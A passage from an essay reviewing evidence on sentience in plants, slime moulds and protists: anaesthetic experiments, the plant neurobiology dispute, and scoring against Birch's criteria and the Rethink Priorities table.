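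General anaesthetics do not block all action potentials. An anaesthetised patient's heart keeps beating, and each beat depends on action potentials. In the brain, according to Draguhn and colleagues, general anaesthetics disrupt the coordination between neurons without silencing them all. Baluška and Yokawa therefore oversimplify when they argue that immobility has the same biological basis in plants, animals and people, the blocking of action potentials. Scientific American also oversimplifies when it describes action potentials as vanishing in an anaesthetised animal.

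Ether acts on a Venus flytrap more like a local anaesthetic. Scherzer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap*, used plants engineered to glow where calcium rises. They bent one trigger hair once a minute, and before the ether each touch sent a wave of calcium across the trap. After two minutes in ether the wave reached only the area around the hairs, and after four minutes it no longer left the hair, though the signal inside the hair was about as strong as before. In fresh air the wave began to return after about seven minutes and crossed the whole trap four minutes later.

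The trap therefore still detected the touch but could not pass the signal on. A dentist's injection similarly stops signals from a tooth reaching the brain while the patient stays awake. The calcium measurements came from only four traps, but they fit the electrical recordings, in which the action potential shrank and then disappeared within about six minutes.

Anaesthetics disable cells of every kind, so a plant is about equally likely to stop moving under ether whether or not it is sentient. The observation is therefore little or no evidence for or against plant sentience. Draguhn and colleagues conclude more firmly that plants are not conscious, but they base this on plants' lack of neurons, not on the drug experiments.

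### The response to injury

Experiments on wounded plants come closer to criterion 4. Damage to a leaf of thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) sends electrical and calcium signals to other leaves, which then produce jasmonic acid, a hormone that switches on defences against insects. Pavlovič, who also worked on the 2018 study, reports that ether cut the response in the wounded leaf to about a quarter of its normal level and blocked it completely in the other leaves.

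Ether thus reduces a plant's response to harm, but it also disrupts other behaviour. *Sending Plants to Sleep*, an 1877 report on experiments in Paris, claimed that ether suspended Mimosa's sensitivity while its "other living properties remain unaffected", but the same report describes how ether stopped cress seeds from germinating. In Pavlovič's own experiments, ether changed the activity of more than half of about 21,500 genes in thale cress. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2026) shows that ether also prevents the plant from bending towards light, by disrupting the distribution of the growth hormone auxin.

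Ether itself stresses plants. It raises calcium inside their cells and activates some of the genes that respond to heat and touch. Tomato plants died after 24 hours in ether vapour, and ether released directly under a flytrap made the trap close. In Marcet's experiments, chloroform also made Mimosa leaves fold before it made them insensitive. A weaker response to wounding under an anaesthetic could therefore mean that the plant is in poor health, which makes it much weaker evidence of pain relief than a dog that stops limping after being given a painkiller.

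Ketamine would be a better test because it is more selective. It blocks a type of glutamate receptor in animals, and plants have related receptors that help to carry wound signals. Pavlovič reports that ketamine weakened and shortened the electrical signals in thale cress but did not stop the response from spreading between leaves. The drug did not affect the closing of flytraps. Two amino acids that hold ketamine in place in the human receptor are missing from the corresponding sites in plants, which may explain the weak effect. This supports Draguhn and colleagues, because it suggests that plants respond more readily to drugs that act on cells in general than to one that fits a particular receptor in nerve cells.

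Lidocaine works in people by blocking voltage-gated sodium channels. Plants lack these channels, yet the drug immobilises Mimosa. It also weakened the electrical signals that rice and tobacco seedlings produced when researchers burned a leaf. Pavlovič, Ševčíková and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* that nobody has measured whether lidocaine blocks Mimosa's action potentials or only the folding of its leaves. At high concentrations the drug also acts on potassium and calcium channels, and a 1 per cent solution can kill plant cells. The result with burned leaves is the nearest thing to a local anaesthetic easing a plant's response to injury, but weaker electrical signals are not evidence of relief unless the dose spares the plant's other functions.

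The clearest selective effect comes from *Chara*, a freshwater alga with very large cells. The fluid inside these cells normally streams continuously and stops when something touches the cell. In a 2024 experiment that Pavlovič describes, the fluid in cells under chloroform kept streaming when they were touched, so paralysis cannot explain the lost response. But the experiment tested touch rather than injury, and a blocked electrical signal would have the same effect. The researchers did not measure electrical signals or calcium, so they could not tell whether the cells had stopped sensing the touch or stopped passing on the signal.

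On this evidence, organisms without neurons clearly show the first kind of result, but there is only partial evidence of the second. An experimenter could look for the second by giving a plant a range of doses of a drug and measuring its responses to a wound, a harmless touch and light at each dose. If some dose reduced only the response to the wound, the drug would be acting on something specific to harm, though that might be nociception alone.

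### Propofol and slime moulds

Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, tested whether propofol, a general anaesthetic that also blocks learning and memory in mammals, impairs memory in a slime mould. Each slime mould crawled through five Y-shaped forks in a row. The first four had an oat flake at the end of the left arm, and the fifth had no flake. The researchers soaked the flakes in 1 per cent propofol in 50 runs, and in another 50 they used only the fatty emulsion in which the drug comes.

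| Fork | Food in left arm | Went left, emulsion only | Went left, propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | Yes | 79% | 54% |
| 4 | Yes | 71% | 59% |
| 5 | No | 41% | 57% |

Kippenberger and colleagues interpret the results as signs of learning and of amnesia caused by propofol. But *Physarum* can detect food chemically, so a cell could have gone left at the second, third and fourth forks because it sensed the flake, without remembering anything. Only the fifth fork tested memory without food, and the untreated cells had no significant preference for the left there. The researchers suggest that the cells may have been full by then, but the untreated cells still showed no memory that propofol could have impaired, and the treated cells went left slightly more often.

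Propofol also seems to repel *Physarum*. In 30 further runs without oat flakes, Kippenberger and colleagues put propofol in one arm of a single fork and plain emulsion in the other, and 75 per cent of the choices were for the plain emulsion. Propofol was always on the right, so a tendency to turn left could have contributed. Still, an aversion to propofol would be enough to make the soaked flakes less attractive, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate an effect on memory from repulsion.

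The researchers did find RNA in *Physarum* resembling that for one type of receptor for GABA, a neurotransmitter. In people, propofol acts on a different type of GABA receptor, and the researchers could not tell whether *Physarum* has that type.

A better experiment would first test whether untreated cells remember. Half the cells would find food on the left and half on the right, and all would then face a fork without food. If they preferred the side where they had found food, the experimenter could repeat the test with propofol mixed evenly into the gel of both arms, so that neither arm was more repellent. The treated cells would also have to crawl at a normal speed. Even a clear loss of memory would be weak evidence about pain, because the experiment involves no injury.

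### Seeking a painkiller

Draguhn and colleagues include self-administration of painkillers among the behaviours that indicate pain, and say that plants show none of them. None of the experiments described above gave an injured organism a choice between a painkiller and a harmless alternative. The propofol fork experiment gave cells a choice, but the cells were uninjured and most avoided the drug.

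Baluška has suggested that plants may relieve their own pain with anaesthetics they make under stress. Stressed plants produce ethylene and divinyl ether, which can both anaesthetise animals, and surgeons used ethylene in the early twentieth century. Draguhn and colleagues agree that the idea may deserve investigation, but point out that plants also use ethylene throughout their lives as a hormone that regulates growth and ageing. Baluška and Yokawa note that anaesthetic substances are particularly abundant in ripe fruit, where relief from injury is an unlikely purpose. Criterion 8 also requires an animal to seek the substance, not just make it.

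*Physarum* would suit a direct test because it moves, makes choices and survives cutting. An experimenter could cut half of a group of plasmodia and let every cell choose between plain gel and gel containing a local anaesthetic. However, a drug that slows movement would hold back cells that entered the gel, which could look like a preference. To avoid this, the experimenter could pair the gels with chemical markers, as in the forked-track test proposed for trade-offs, and then test the cells with the drug removed. If only the cut cells preferred the drug's marker, slowed movement would be an unlikely explanation, but the experimenter would still need to check that the drug had not helped the wound to close.

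## The dispute over plant neurobiology and plant consciousness

Plant neurobiology is a research programme, begun in the mid-2000s, that describes plant signalling in terms borrowed from neuroscience. František Baluška, who helped to found it, takes the effects of anaesthetics as a sign that plants are conscious. Critics first attacked the programme's vocabulary and later the idea that plants feel. The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides conflate four claims: that plants signal electrically, process information, have cognition, and feel. Almost everyone accepts the first two, but neither implies that plants feel.

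### From a quarrel over words to one about feeling

Shortly after 2000, the botanist Anthony Trewavas published an article called *Plant Intelligence*, and Firn published a critical reply in the same journal. *The botanical multiverse of Peter Barlow* describes Trewavas's article as a turning point that led to plant neurobiology. Baluška helped organise the field's first symposium in 2005. Stokes reports in *Plant neurobiology sprouts anew* that Baluška thinks the word "neuron" comes from the Greek for a vegetable fibre and suggests that "maybe it's time to steal it back."

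In *Plant neurobiology*, Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006) set out a programme for studying how a plant coordinates foraging, flowering and defence across its whole body. They complained that biologists had avoided comparing plants with nervous systems, partly because of *The Secret Life of Plants*, a 1973 book claiming that plants are attuned to human emotions. Their boldest comparison concerned auxin, a growth hormone that passes from cell to cell. They suggested that cells release it in small membrane packets, much as neurons release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. They discussed plant intelligence as an ability to process information and reach good decisions, but did not argue that plants feel.

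A year later, 36 plant scientists objected in *Plant neurobiology: no brain, no gain?* (Alpi, Amrhein and colleagues, 2007). They wrote that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants, and that the new field added nothing to the understanding of plant signalling. They also rejected the comparison of auxin to a neurotransmitter, because auxin, unlike neurotransmitters, travels from cell to cell over long distances, and because known transporter proteins are enough to explain how fast it moves. Pores called plasmodesmata also join many plant cells directly. If electrical signals can pass through these pores, the cells don't need a chemical to carry them across a gap.

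Alpi and colleagues granted that plants have action potentials, voltage-gated channels, substances resembling neurotransmitters, and long-distance signals. They denied that these together form anything with the structure of a nerve.

*Consciousness and cognition in plants* (Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2021) quotes two replies from 2007. Brenner's group answered that the field filled a gap in plant biology, and Trewavas answered that neurobiological concepts help scientists imagine solutions to difficult problems. Both replies defend the vocabulary as useful, which it could be even if plants have no synapses. The Society for Plant Neurobiology, founded in 2005, voted in May 2009 to become the Society for Plant Signaling and Behavior. The society says the change broadened its outlook, while critics call it a retreat.

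The argument about feeling peaked in 2019, when Taiz, Alkon and colleagues published *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness*. Six of the eight researchers had signed the 2007 letter. They no longer objected much to the word "intelligence", which has at least 70 definitions, and they praised work from both camps on electrical signalling. They objected to the claim by Gagliano and others that plants have feelings and intentions, and judged the likelihood of plant consciousness "effectively nil". In 2020, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues answered 12 claims about plant consciousness in *Debunking a myth*. Four of these five researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper, so the number of critical papers is a poor guide to how many botanists reject plant consciousness.

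The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo take a more cautious position than Gagliano. In 2021 they said they were offering no positive argument for plant consciousness and asked only for an open debate. In *Plant Sentience* (2023) they wrote that it was time to take the hypothesis seriously, and 30 commentaries followed.

The dispute is heated partly because of what might follow if plants could feel, but neither those consequences nor researchers' motives are evidence about whether they do. Gagliano has linked plant cognition to the moral standing of plants. Taiz and colleagues suspect that worry about the environment inspires such ideas, and compare them with those of the Romantic biologists who attributed lust to flowers. Mallatt and colleagues fear that belief in plant consciousness will divert research money and lead to restrictions on experiments.

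| Claim | Main evidence | Who accepts it | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants signal electrically | Recordings from many species | Both sides | How closely the signals resemble those of nerves |
| Plants process information | The flytrap's response to repeated touches; roots that respond to several conditions at once | Both sides, in a broad sense | Whether the information comes together anywhere |
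| Plants have cognition | Anticipation, choice between resources, contested learning | Trewavas, Calvo, Segundo-Ortin | Whether the word fits, and whether plants do more than respond to stimuli |
| Plants feel | Indirect arguments from behaviour and signalling | Baluška, Gagliano; Segundo-Ortin and Calvo treat it as open | Almost everything |

### Electrical signals and wounds

Brenner and colleagues trace recordings of electrical signals in plants back to 1873, when John Burdon-Sanderson measured them in a Venus flytrap. In 1963 Gunar and Sinyukhin reported action potentials in plants of the cucumber family, which shows that plants that don't move quickly can also produce these signals. By then, the Indian physicist Jagadish Chandra Bose had concluded that plants have a nervous system. According to *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021), Bose found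 that pulses travelled along the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar, at 12 to 40 centimetres a second. He also found that constant repetition tired the tissue, and that a stimulus too weak to trigger a response could make it more responsive to the next one.

A plant's action potential usually starts when calcium enters the cell, whereas a neuron's starts when sodium enters. In the plant cell, chloride then flows out, which changes the voltage further, and potassium flows out to restore it. Mallatt and colleagues give speeds of 4 to 60 centimetres a second for plants and 0.5 to 100 metres a second for animals. A plant cell also loses salt each time it fires, which draws water out, whereas an animal's action potential leaves the balance of salt and water unchanged. Taiz and colleagues argue that such pulses regulated water long before any organism used them to communicate. Some single-celled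 algae fire action potentials although they have no neighbouring cells to signal to.

This explains the origin of the pulses well, but it is a poor argument about what they do now. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo point out that ion channels are also older than nervous systems, yet neurons use them. *Intelligence without neurons* (2021) proposes a better test, which is whether the plant uses the electrical change to transmit information. *Mimosa* passes, because touching one leaflet makes others further along the stem fold. This shows that its tissue can carry a signal, which is much less than a brain does.

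Wounds produce a different signal, which switches on defences in other leaves. Damaged cells leak glutamate, which opens channels in neighbouring cells and lets calcium in. A wave of calcium then spreads through the veins, together with a slow electrical change called a variation potential. Glutamate is also a neurotransmitter in animals, and Brenner and colleagues note that thale cress has 20 genes similar to those for animal glutamate receptors. Mallatt and colleagues reply that the plant receptors seem mainly to control the flow of calcium rather than to pass messages between cells as in a brain. These functions overlap, however, because the flow of calcium helps carry the wound signal.

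Mallatt and colleagues call variation potentials the closest thing plants have to the nerve signals that lead to pain, but they list several differences. A variation potential travels about a millimetre a second, so it would take nearly 17 minutes to cover a metre, while a signal in the slow human nerve fibres that respond to injury takes half a second to two seconds. Each variation potential lasts more than five minutes and weakens as it spreads, and the tissue cannot produce another for at least ten minutes.

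The limit on how much information the signal can convey counts more against plant sentience than its slow speed, since a slow organism might conceivably feel things slowly. A neuron can signal a worse injury by firing more often, but a plant can send at most six variation potentials an hour along the same route. Differences in their size could carry some information, but at any given leaf, a small wound nearby would be hard to distinguish from a large one far away.

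Even if a plant's wound signals matched nerve signals perfectly, this would establish only nociception. Whether the plant could feel the wound would depend on what receives the signal.

### The search for a plant brain

Charles Darwin wrote in 1880 that the tip of a root "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Baluška and colleagues revived the idea and placed a "brain-like command centre" in the transition zone, a band of cells between the part of the root tip where cells divide most and the part where they lengthen. They pointed to contacts between these cells that look somewhat like synapses. In 2009 Masi and colleagues added recordings of synchronised electrical oscillations in the root tip.

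According to Taiz and colleagues, Rehm and Gradmann later showed that the oscillations were probably artefacts of the electrodes. Taiz and colleagues add that the root tip is not the only part of a plant that directs the growth of others. Shoot tips control buds, leaves trigger flowering, and developing fruit can set off the ageing of a whole plant. If influencing other parts made an organ a brain, the entire plant would be a brain, and comparing the root tip to one would explain nothing.

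Mallatt and colleagues also object that cells do not stay long in the proposed command centre, the root's transition zone. As a root grows, it leaves older cells behind, and in maize the zone's whole population moves out about every 4.7 hours. This turnover is a serious obstacle to a network whose connections take time to form. It does not exclude every kind of memory, since cells can pass on a learned state, as *Stentor* does when its daughter cells inherit its habituation. But a similar claim about roots would need evidence that incoming cells take over the state of the ones they replace.

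Many proponents do not propose a command centre. Calvo, Trewavas and others have suggested that the phloem acts as a network, because cross-links join its parallel strands. Mallatt and colleagues answer that young stem segments and seedlings lack these cross-links, yet perform much of the bending and searching that proponents regard as intelligent. This is a strong objection, because the behaviour occurs without the structure that is supposed to produce it. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* instead places consciousness in the meristems, the growing regions where cells divide, and seedlings do have these. The paper concedes that plants have no anatomical brain but insists that they could have a functional equivalent.

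### Information, cognition and anticipation

The Venus flytrap is the clearest case of information processing. One touch on a trigger hair does not normally close the trap, but a second touch within 20 to 30 seconds does. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo note that the trap releases digestive enzymes only after about five touches. Even Taiz and colleagues accept this "counting" as a type of short-term memory.

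A simple mechanism is enough to make a trap close only when two touches come close together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each touch adds 1 to the level of some substance in the trap, that half the substance disappears every 25 seconds, and that the trap closes when the level reaches 1.5. One touch is not enough. A second touch 20 seconds later raises the level to 1.57 and closes the trap, but a second touch after 40 seconds raises it only to 1.33, and the trap stays open. This mechanism, called a leaky integrator, also reproduces simple habituation.

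In other examples, plants choose among sources of information. Thale cress makes more toxins in response to the vibrations of a chewing caterpillar, but not to those of wind or insect song. Dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards the scent of tomato rather than that of wheat. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo call such behaviour cognitive when it is adaptive, flexible, anticipatory and directed at a goal. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) defines cognition more broadly, as acquiring, storing and using information to regulate behaviour, a definition that includes all life.

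Taiz and colleagues prefer to reserve the word for conscious learning and understanding, and to describe what plants do as the product of genetic information shaped by natural selection. Much of this disagreement is about wording, but it also involves the factual question of whether plants ever do more than respond to a stimulus that is present.

Mallatt and colleagues say that nobody has shown this, and describe an experiment with hunting spiders as the standard to meet. Each spider started at the top of a cylinder, where it could see prey on one of two perches. To reach the prey, it had to climb down to the ground, where the prey was out of sight, and choose between two winding routes made of bent poles. Clear plastic sealed in the prey's scent. The spiders had never seen the apparatus, but they usually chose the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, so they must have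 kept some representation of the goal while it was out of sight.

Plants may come closer to this than Mallatt and colleagues allow. The leaves of the mallow *Lavatera cretica* turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report that the leaves keep doing this for some days without any sun to track. No stimulus guides them to the right position. However, a daily clock and a stored direction would be enough to produce this movement, whereas the spider had to work out a route it had never taken.

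The two sides also disagree about what some experiments found. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo cite one by Latzel and Münzbergová as showing that wild strawberries can associate light levels with soil nutrients. Mallatt and colleagues reviewed the results. Plants trained to find nutrients in the light later put more biomass into lit patches, as predicted, but not more offshoots. Plants trained in the shade tended to do the reverse. A chemical treatment meant to erase learning had one significant effect, the opposite of what was predicted. These mixed results don't show learning, and experiments on *Mimosa* and peas haven't yet securely shown it either.

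Birch (2023), in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, argues that much of what people describe as plant choice is growing differently in different conditions. Animal development also varies with conditions, but nobody treats that as evidence of sentience, because sentience is a product of development and does not guide it. Birch argues that the same standard should apply to plants.

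This is fair but not conclusive, since plants move mainly by growing. Excluding all evidence from growth would rule out most plant behaviour, whatever its cause. The test should be whether the growth responds to conditions in a way that local chemistry cannot explain. Local chemistry might explain the growth of the pea roots that seemed to take risks on variable soil.

### The critics' argument

Taiz and colleagues and Mallatt and colleagues together make roughly the following case:

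1. In the animals known to be conscious, consciousness depends on a brain.
2. It depends on the brain's complex organisation, in which vast numbers of cells exchange signals in both directions.
3. Plants have no neurons, and nobody has found anything else in them with a comparable organisation.
4. Plant behaviour can be explained without consciousness.
5. Plants are therefore almost certainly not conscious.

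The first premise has good support, since damage to the brain reduces human consciousness and the loss of other cells does not. For the second premise, the critics rely on a survey of animals by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt. The survey asked whether an animal's nervous system maps its body and surroundings through several senses, and whether the animal can learn an entirely new whole-body action from reward or punishment, as a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it. Vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives met both criteria.

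Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that nobody knows which biological features consciousness requires, so concluding that plants lack it because they lack brains "begs the very question". This is correct if the second premise means that only neurons can produce consciousness. Feinberg and Mallatt's tests partly avoid this objection, because a plant could in principle learn a new action from reward, or contain a detailed map of its surroundings, without neurons. Nobody has found a plant that does either.

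The tests still need their own justification, and Mallatt and colleagues acknowledge that they are assumptions. They find it reassuring that both tests identify the same animals. But these animals also have the most complex brains, so the tests might give the same result because both measure what complex brains can do, which may not be the same as being conscious.

The critics' argument is circular in a second, less obvious way. Mallatt and colleagues reject simple learning as evidence of consciousness because a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks. They assume that the cord feels nothing, which they describe as the dominant view. That view is reasonable, but its main support is the premise that consciousness depends on the brain. A person with a severed spinal cord can't tell us whether the cord feels anything, because any report comes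 from the brain. The critics therefore use the premise about the brain to discount behaviour, and then cite the lack of convincing behaviour in support of their conclusion.

Mallatt and colleagues treat feedback in a similar way. They say that researchers have found only one-way electrical signals in plants, not the two-way exchange that seems to accompany consciousness in brains. They mention an apparent exception in peas and other legumes, whose shoots and roots signal back and forth to control the growth of nodules, the swellings that house nitrogen-fixing bacteria. They dismiss this exception because most of the steps are chemical, but counting only electrical loops would favour animals from the start. A better reason to dismiss it is that the loop regulates one process and doesn't bring different kinds of information together.

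Critics of plant consciousness still have a respectable inductive argument once the circular reasoning is removed. Every uncontroversial case of consciousness involves a complex brain, and plants have nothing known to perform the same function. This supports a low probability of plant consciousness, but concluding that the probability is "effectively nil" also requires assuming that consciousness can arise in only one way.

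### The proponents' argument

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue for a weaker conclusion:

1. Consciousness evolved, and probably helps organisms to control flexible behaviour directed at goals.
2. Plants show behaviour of this kind.
3. Nobody knows which physical structures consciousness needs.
4. The lack of a brain therefore does not rule out plant sentience, and plant behaviour gives a reason to investigate it.

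The first and third premises are in tension. The evidence that consciousness helps to control behaviour comes from humans and other animals with brains. If we may generalise from them about what consciousness does, it is unclear why we may not also generalise about what produces it. A proponent could answer that very different organisms can share a function more easily than a structure, as octopuses and people share sight. But we recognise sight in an octopus by what it lets the animal do, whereas plants could do everything described in the second premise without feeling anything.

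Some proponents argue in a circle. Baluška and Reber, quoted by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, call a non-sentient organism "an evolutionary dead-end" because every organism has to interact with its environment to survive. This assumes that interaction requires feeling, which is what they need to show. Trewavas and colleagues propose to look for links between a plant's level of sentience and the complexity of its electrical signalling and veins. That would be a good test if anyone could measure sentience separately, but they also propose using electrical recordings as an indicator of sentience.

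The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that the absence of neurons settles the question. How far it should persuade anyone else depends largely on how likely they already thought plant sentience was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that plants are sentient and a proponent with odds of 1 to 20, and that flexible behaviour is twice as likely in a sentient organism as in a non-sentient one. Observing such behaviour raises the critic's odds to 1 to 5,000 and the proponent's to 1 to 10. Neither has reasoned in a circle, but their odds still differ by a factor of 500.

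However, the two sides disagree about something observable, which is whether signals in plants loop back. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory requires such loops, and holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, working together, contain information that they do not contain separately. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, Mediano and colleagues suggest that a plant's veins and meristems together could form such a system. The critics say that plants lack the loops.

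To show that a plant has a feedback loop, an experimenter would have to show that a signal from one part sets off a return signal from another, and that the return signal changes what the first part does next. The obvious method is to block the return path, but this is difficult because cutting or chilling a stem triggers other electrical signals. Finding a loop would be consistent with plant consciousness but wouldn't confirm it, since feedback loops also regulate blood pressure without anyone feeling them.

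### Where the parties stand

The critics have not changed their position, and in their 2023 commentary on *Plant Sentience*, Robinson, Blatt and colleagues wrote that the published evidence does not support its claims. Their title says that plants lack the neurotransmitters and pathways "required for sentience in animals", but proponents would answer that "in animals" leaves open whether plants need them too. Birch is nearly as sceptical. According to SelfAwarePatterns, the most inclusive view that Birch treats as reasonable in his 2024 book still requires a vertebrate midbrain or some comparable structure in invertebrates.

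Calvo and Segundo-Ortin (2023), in *Plant sentience revisited*, answer the commentators partly by warning against double standards for plants and animals. Gutfreund (2023), in *Questions about sentience are not scientific but cultural*, agrees that the two cases are connected, but argues that complex behaviour gives no scientific reason to credit plants with sentience, and that the attempt to use it as one exposes the weakness of the science of animal consciousness too. At the other extreme, *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023) concludes that plants are conscious from a theory that every cell is conscious.

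In 2024, Kingsland and Taiz accused plant neurobiologists of misreading older botanists, and two replies accused Kingsland and Taiz of the same. One disputed passage is a 1908 remark by the botanist Daniel MacDougal that *Mimosa* shows no choice, decision "or anything except the most generalized form of consciousness". Kingsland and Taiz took the phrase to mean only an ability to respond to stimuli. *Matthew 7:3* (2024) objects that this explains away what MacDougal wrote, and *Plant intelligence dux* (2024) says that they gave no justification for this reading. The replies have a point about the quotation, but MacDougal's wording is not evidence about whether plants are conscious.

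*Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026) separates two questions in the debate over Gagliano's work: whether other laboratories can repeat the results, and whether researchers are justified in extending words such as "memory" from animals to plants. Several recent papers address the second question. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* treats a bacterium's avoidance of toxins as a basic form of sentience. Plants easily qualify as sentient under that definition, but it combines a preference for good conditions, which anyone can observe, with an experience of those conditions, which critics deny plants have.

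*Plant emotion revisited* (2026) answers the 12 objections of Mallatt and colleagues by proposing a plant "emotion" that need not be conscious, and so drops the claim that plants are conscious, which they had attacked. *G. T. Fechner (1848)* instead suggests that plants might be sentient without higher cognitive processes. If so, learning experiments would provide little evidence for or against plant sentience.

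## How many markers these organisms satisfy, and what follows

Learning is only one of Birch and colleagues' eight criteria, so a plant or a cell could fail it and still have a case for sentience. They scored only cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs, but their criteria are strict enough to be worth trying on organisms without neurons too.

### Scoring cells and plants on the eight criteria

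In the table, "shown" would mean that the evidence supports the high or very high confidence that Birch and colleagues require. "Contested" means that researchers have reported the behaviour but a serious rival explanation remains. "Not shown" covers negative results and experiments that nobody seems to have done.

| Criterion | Ciliates | *Physarum* | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociception | Ruled out by anatomy: touch channels, but no sensory neurons | Ruled out by anatomy: chemical receptors, but no sensory neurons | Ruled out by anatomy: wound signals, but no sensory neurons |
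| Sensory integration | Ruled out by anatomy: no brain | Ruled out by anatomy: no brain | Ruled out by anatomy: no brain |
| Integrated nociception | Ruled out by anatomy: no nerves | Ruled out by anatomy: no nerves | Ruled out by anatomy: no nerves |
| Analgesia | Not shown: opioid-like receptors in one species, but no sign of relief | Not shown: the propofol test involved no injury | Contested: lidocaine weakens responses to burning, but may disable cells in general |
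| Motivational trade-offs | Not shown: the avoidance experiments did not vary the food | Contested: accepts light for richer food, perhaps without comparing them | Contested: energy-starved *Mimosa* closes less, perhaps from weakness |
| Flexible self-protection | Not shown: avoidance escalates, but the cell tends no wound | Not shown: no sign of guarding a wound | Not shown: wounds set off chemical defences, not tending |
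| Associative learning | Contested: good controls in *Paramecium*, but small groups | Not shown: no convincing case | Contested: the pea result did not replicate |
| Analgesia preference | Not shown: no test | Not shown: uninjured cells mostly avoided the drug | Not shown: no test |

Two verdicts on the drug criterion rely on evidence from surveys of sentience research. Rethink Priorities mentions opioid-like receptors in the ciliate *Tetrahymena*, but these receptors can have other uses. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of the evidence on fish pain, describes an experiment in which spraying *Mimosa* leaves with lidocaine reduced their response to lit matches.

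On a strict reading, ciliates, *Physarum* and plants meet none of the criteria. A loose reading counts every contested result as a success and accepts any receptor that responds to harm in place of a nociceptor. On that reading, ciliates and *Physarum* meet two criteria and plants meet four. On Birch and colleagues' scale, meeting two criteria is some evidence of sentience and meeting four is substantial evidence. Crump and colleagues also find substantial evidence of sentience in lobsters and hermit crabs, which meet three.

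The plants' score of four combines results from different species. The trade-off comes from *Mimosa* and the learning from peas, so *Mimosa* alone scores three and peas alone score two. The learning point is also doubtful because the criterion concerns learning about harm, whereas the fan in the pea experiment signalled light, which peas seek. Even a perfect replication would not meet that criterion.

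The strict reading is the fairer comparison, because Birch and colleagues hold animals to it. They give hermit crabs no credit for their trade-offs, for example, because they have only medium confidence in them. But on this reading, behaviour sometimes adds little to the case for an animal. For penaeid shrimps, a group that includes many farmed prawns, Birch and colleagues have high confidence in one criterion, having nociceptors. Their confidence is low or very low for all four criteria that involve behaviour, so on those four alone these shrimps do no better than *Paramecium*.

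Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended that the law treat all decapods as sentient. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, a later account of the review, explains that the team found no clear evidence that any cephalopod or decapod fails a criterion. When an animal did not satisfy one, the reason was always a lack of evidence, and researchers have barely studied shrimps. It is reasonable to give shrimps the benefit of the doubt, because they have nervous systems and well-studied relatives that score higher. Plants have neither, so a lack of experiments is a much weaker reason to leave open the possibility that they are sentient.

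### The Rethink Priorities table

In 2019, Rethink Priorities published a much larger table, covering 53 features and 18 taxa (groups of organisms): 12 kinds of invertebrate, three vertebrates (cows, chickens and humans), and, for comparison, plants, protists and prokaryotes. Protists are a loose category of mostly single-celled organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The team concentrated on one of them, *Paramecium*. Prokaryotes are bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus. Rethink Priorities included the three comparison groups because most people believe they lack consciousness, so their scores suggest how common each feature is in organisms that aren't sentient.

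Rethink Priorities sorted the direct evidence into four bands according to the probability that an organism has a feature: "likely no" (below 25 per cent), "lean no" (25 to 50 per cent), "lean yes" (50 to 75 per cent) and "likely yes" (above 75 per cent). The team used "not observed" when indirect studies should have revealed a feature but did not, and "unknown" when it found no studies. A positive score is the share of features marked "lean yes" or "likely yes".

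The table below gives the positive scores for the three comparison groups and four kinds of animal. The last column excludes the unknowns and uses the published percentages.

| Group | Positive, of all scored features | Unknown | Positive, of features with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 71.4% | 20.4% | 90% |
| Octopuses | 63.2% | 28.6% | 89% |
| *C. elegans* (nematode) | 40.8% | 44.9% | 74% |
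| Protists | 24.5% | 42.9% | 43% |
| Moon jellyfish | 12% | 64% | 33% |
| Plants | 10.5% | 43.8% | 15% |
| Prokaryotes | 10.2% | 42.9% | 18% |

The percentages correspond to 12 of 49 features for protists and five of 49 for prokaryotes. The total is 49 rather than 53 because a few entries, such as average lifespan, are numbers or comments. The published plant percentages contain a small error, as they add up to 102 per cent. According to a footnote, plants do not show 85.2 per cent of the studied features, which fits 23 of 27, so they probably have four positive features rather than five.

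Many of the protists' 12 points are for basic abilities, such as moving away from harm, navigating, and the simplest kinds of learning. Rethink Priorities notes that almost all of these responses appear automatic, and that the most sophisticated ones often occur unconsciously in people. Some of the bacteria's points are for chemotaxis, which is swimming towards better chemical conditions, and for channels that keep *Escherichia coli* from bursting under pressure.

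No single protist has all 12 features. The spatial memory belongs to a slime mould, the opioid-like receptors to *Tetrahymena*, and the conditioning to *Paramecium*. Rethink Priorities criticised Sneddon and Elwood for pooling species like this, and acknowledges that its own table has the same weakness. It gives plants as an example, because *Mimosa*, the Venus flytrap and a few other fast-moving species are overrepresented. The plant score may also be out of date, since the team credited plants with probable classical conditioning before Markel failed to replicate the pea result.

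Protists have twice the positive score of moon jellyfish, even though jellyfish have neurons and protists do not. Researchers have neglected jellyfish, but protists still score higher when the unknowns are left out. If these features tracked whatever neurons add, jellyfish should score higher.

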